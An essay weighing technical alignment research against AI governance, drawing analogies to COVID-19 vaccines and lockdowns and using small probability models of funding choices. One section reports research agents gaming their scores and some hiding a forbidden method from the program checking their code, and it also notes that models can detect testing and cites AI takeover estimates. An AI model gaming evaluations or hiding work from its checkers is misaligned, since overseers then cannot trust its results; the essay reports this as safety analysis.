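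In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful that crises can lead to reform, provided that institutions are ready. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and existing international forums quickly agreed on stricter rules for banks. In 2017 the WannaCry cyberattack infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. Britain, which had a new cybersecurity centre, reformed its crisis response, but few international rules followed because no international body had the authority to make them. They use COVID-19 as a warning, because WHO could not enforce anything, governments quarrelled over who was to blame, and countries secured their own supplies first.

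They recommend drafting treaties before they are politically possible. For example, one amendment to the treaty protecting the ozone layer was ready years before countries adopted it in 2016. They also want governments to give AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, formal powers to act in a crisis.

A handful of cases cannot establish a general rule. WHO and its International Health Regulations existed well before 2020, so having an institution is not enough. South Korea supports the argument better than any of the paper's own examples, because it had its emergency procedure for authorising tests ready before COVID-19 arrived.

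### Is political will now the bottleneck?

In the summer of 2026 the head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, argued that the main constraint was political will and no longer research, because companies were not using the methods they already had. SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, gave the highest-rated company 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would have scored 59%.

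The same argument relied on estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carried on roughly as it was, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to apply safety measures, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement that slowed development. Greenblatt has since raised the 7% estimate to about 19%, which lowers the relative reduction in risk from 84% to 58%. These estimates are one expert's judgement, and such a large change in a short time shows that the evidence constrains them only loosely.

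Even if the estimates were exact, they would not show what governance achieves alone, because much of the benefit of a slowdown comes from giving researchers time to find and apply better methods. Crediting political will with all of that benefit is like crediting an early, well-run vaccination campaign with every death it would have prevented, and the vaccine with none.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers", because there are far more promising ideas than people to test them. Several of them work for Anthropic, an AI company, and CeSIA's head runs an organisation that lobbies policymakers, so each side wants more of the kind of work it does. Both could still be right, because AI safety can have a technical bottleneck, if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and a governance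 one, if companies neglect known precautions on today's systems.

CeSIA's proposal is also narrower than it first sounds. American AI governance had about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and the think tank's head wanted between one and three advocates per researcher. That change could be right within governance even if technical work deserves more of the total budget.

### The case for technology first

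Until December 2020, even the most competent health ministries had no authorised COVID-19 vaccine to distribute. In the models, having the vaccine 232 days earlier prevented several times as many deaths as sharing the actual supply better. People who prioritise technical work expect technical progress on alignment to matter in the same way. A treaty requiring companies to build only safe systems would achieve little if nobody knew how to build them.

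They also argue that a good enough tool needs less cooperation. British hospitals could adopt dexamethasone at once because it was cheap and already on their shelves. For an AI company, the choice might look like this:

adopt the safety method if b + q × F > c

where c is the cost of the method, b is the company's own benefit from it, F is the fine for not using it and q is the chance of being caught. Suppose that the method costs $100 million and saves the company $30 million in accidents and lost customers. A regulator would then need a fine of more than $140 million with a 50% chance of catching offenders. If researchers cut the cost to $20 million, the company would adopt the method without any regulator.

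This is a good argument for making existing methods easier to use. CeSIA's head complains that more than a year after Anthropic published an effective filter against dangerous requests, smaller companies still had no ready-made version. But low cost does not guarantee adoption, as people showed when they refused free COVID-19 vaccines. A company that believes it is in a race may also worry much more about a few weeks' delay than about the money.

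### Where the analogy breaks down

Vaccine researchers had a clear endpoint. By comparing how many people fell ill in two groups, they could settle whether a vaccine prevented illness in the short term. Alignment researchers can count lies or harmful answers in a test, but those are only proxies for what a more capable system might do when it has real power. Suppose that a model passes 10,000 tests without a serious failure. The rule used for vaccine side effects then gives 95% confidence that the failure rate under those conditions is below

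3 / 10,000 = 0.03%

At that rate, a billion uses could still produce 300,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test. It may not, because some AI models, unlike a virus in a clinical trial, can detect that they are being tested.

Far fewer parties would also have to cooperate on AI. Vaccine refusal involved millions of individuals, whereas only a few companies and governments control the most advanced AI. The interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* discusses a slowdown that would rest on a verified deal between the US and Chinese governments. Reaching and checking an agreement among so few parties should be easier than changing millions of minds.

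However, each participant matters much more. A vaccination campaign that reaches 90% of people is a great success. If five companies must all obey a limit, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all five obey is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

Having few actors makes AI development easier to restrain only if somebody can detect and stop any actor that cheats. This advantage may also shrink as cheaper methods let smaller organisations build dangerous systems.

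The third difference is how easily people can correct mistakes. The FDA let laboratories drop the faulty part of the first American test, and health agencies eventually changed their advice on masks. Many people died in the meantime, but the institutions survived and could improve. If a superintelligence took control, people might be unable to correct the mistake. Shah expects the causes of misalignment to appear first in weaker systems, where researchers can fix them safely. If so, AI safety can still rely on trial and error for most of the work. Otherwise, the pandemic makes both the technical work and the governance work look easier than they are.

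### Cheaper research, but not yet better judgement

Some technical safety work already takes much less human effort because of AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored each model on tests whose questions the agents could not see.

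The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents didn't know about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

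Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents worked on each fault together, so

agents: 5 × 6.4 × $4 = $128

one human researcher: 8 × $150 = $1,200

Neither figure includes the cost of the chips. The comparison also favours the agents, because the humans could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, this kind of work has clearly become much cheaper.

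But agents need a score to improve, and there is no score for some of the most worrying faults. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method hoping for a lucky result. A few agents tried to hide a forbidden method from the program that checked their code. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but an agent that tried harder to deceive its supervisors would be much more dangerous in research where nobody can check the answer.

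Choosing which research to do is one such task. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) asked experienced safety researchers to rate research proposals, then kept 92 pairs in which the researchers strongly preferred one proposal. The best AI model picked the same proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Two other models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance even though they were among the best at general work as agents.

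A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had little chance to think or look things up. The researchers and the models might both do better with more time. But the human result is still worrying, since experts disagreed fairly often even about pairs chosen because the preference was strong. Vaccine researchers did not have to settle such questions by taste, because they could run a trial and count how many people got sick.

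Cheaper research affects how to divide a budget in two opposite ways. It is a reason to spend more on technical work, because each dollar buys more progress. But if AI agents can do most of the measurable work at little cost, human researchers will do more good by designing better tests and judging results, or by getting companies to use the methods. CeSIA's head expects the second effect to be larger, because AI cannot speed up agreement between people as easily as it speeds up experiments. That reasoning is plausible for treaties, but less so for tasks such as drafting rules and checking compliance.

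### Buying time

Some of the most ambitious governance proposals aim to slow AI development. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes how decisive action by the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is meant as a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that its writers do not think people can prevent superintelligence, only delay it until the world is ready.

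The English lockdown saved lives by postponing infections, even when people caught the virus later, because doctors were learning to treat it. Similarly, a ten-year delay would be worth much more if alignment researchers used it well, and much less if the best researchers had nothing to test or no computers to test it on.

One reader of AI Futures Project's scenario objected that it assumes politicians will soon share the safety community's view of AI and China. The reader added that a president who did accept that view might simply take over the AI companies. Both are fair criticisms of a plan that depends on two rival governments making an unusual choice and keeping to it.

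Governments would also need to know what companies were doing. Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and that China cannot accept outside access to its companies' models. Regulators could end up as poorly informed as the FDA was about the failure of the CDC's first test kits. Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could prevent this, but they would need the freedom to publish bad news, and somebody else would need the power to act on it.

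### A small model of the choice

Suppose that a good outcome needs both a working alignment method and institutions that make companies use it. Let t be the chance that the method exists in time and g the chance that institutions do their part if it does:

chance of success = t × g

With t = 0.5 and g = 0.2, the chance is 10%. Raising t to 0.51 brings it to 10.2%, while raising g to 0.21 brings it to 10.5%. An equal improvement in governance therefore raises the chance two and a half times as much, because governance is the weaker part.

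But effort may not buy equal improvements. If $10 million would raise t by 0.05 or g by 0.01, then

gain from technical work = 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.010

gain from governance work = 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

Technical work is now twice as good a use of the money, even though governance is still the weaker part. Governance work is the better use here only if the same money raises g by more than 0.02. People who conclude from failing institutions that the next dollar should go to institutions are leaving out the comparison between what that dollar would achieve there and what it would achieve in technical work.

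The answer changes again if either part would be enough alone. A safety method might be so cheap that every company adopts it without rules, or an agreement might keep superintelligence from being built until it no longer mattered how soon researchers solved alignment. If the two chances are independent,

chance of success = 1 − (1 − t) × (1 − g) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 60%

| | Both parts needed | Either part enough |
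|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of success now | 10% | 60% |
| Gain from raising t by 0.01 | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Gain from raising g by 0.01 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

When either part is enough, improving the stronger one does more good, because the weaker one seldom succeeds where the stronger has failed. If it is unclear which case applies, the two columns can be averaged, weighted by the probability of each case. If s is the probability that either part is enough, raising t by 0.01 gains 0.2 + 0.6s points, and raising g by the same amount gains 0.5 points for any s. The two gains are equal at s = 0.5.

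During COVID-19, earlier vaccines and better delivery together prevented more deaths than the sum of their separate effects, while an early lockdown and an early vaccine would have prevented some of the same deaths. For AI, s is probably below one half, since companies have been slow to adopt even existing methods, and a permanent ban looks less likely than a delay. With these invented numbers, an s below one half favours governance when the improvements are equal, but a modest difference in how much improvement each dollar buys would reverse that.

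### What a real allocation would need

The most important missing numbers are how much one more researcher would raise t and how much one more advocate or official would raise g. The pandemic cannot provide them, because it shows what past spending achieved in another field. Technical funders have imperfect benchmarks, while governance funders have no comparable measure. CeSIA's head counted 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, but that count does not measure progress towards a law.

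Funders would also need to know which work could backfire. A badly written rule can be hard to remove, and a technique that makes models more obedient may also make them more profitable and speed up the AI race. A good alignment researcher may also be a poor lobbyist, so funders can't assume that money moved from technical work to governance will pay for equally skilled people.

Finally, technical and governance work take different lengths of time. American campaigners often expect a major law to take six to ten years, so an ordinary campaign that began in 2026 would succeed between 2032 and 2036, but the AI Futures Project's plan needs an agreement between the United States and China by 2029. A crisis could shorten the wait, but negotiators would still have to start drafting before anyone knew which alignment methods would work.
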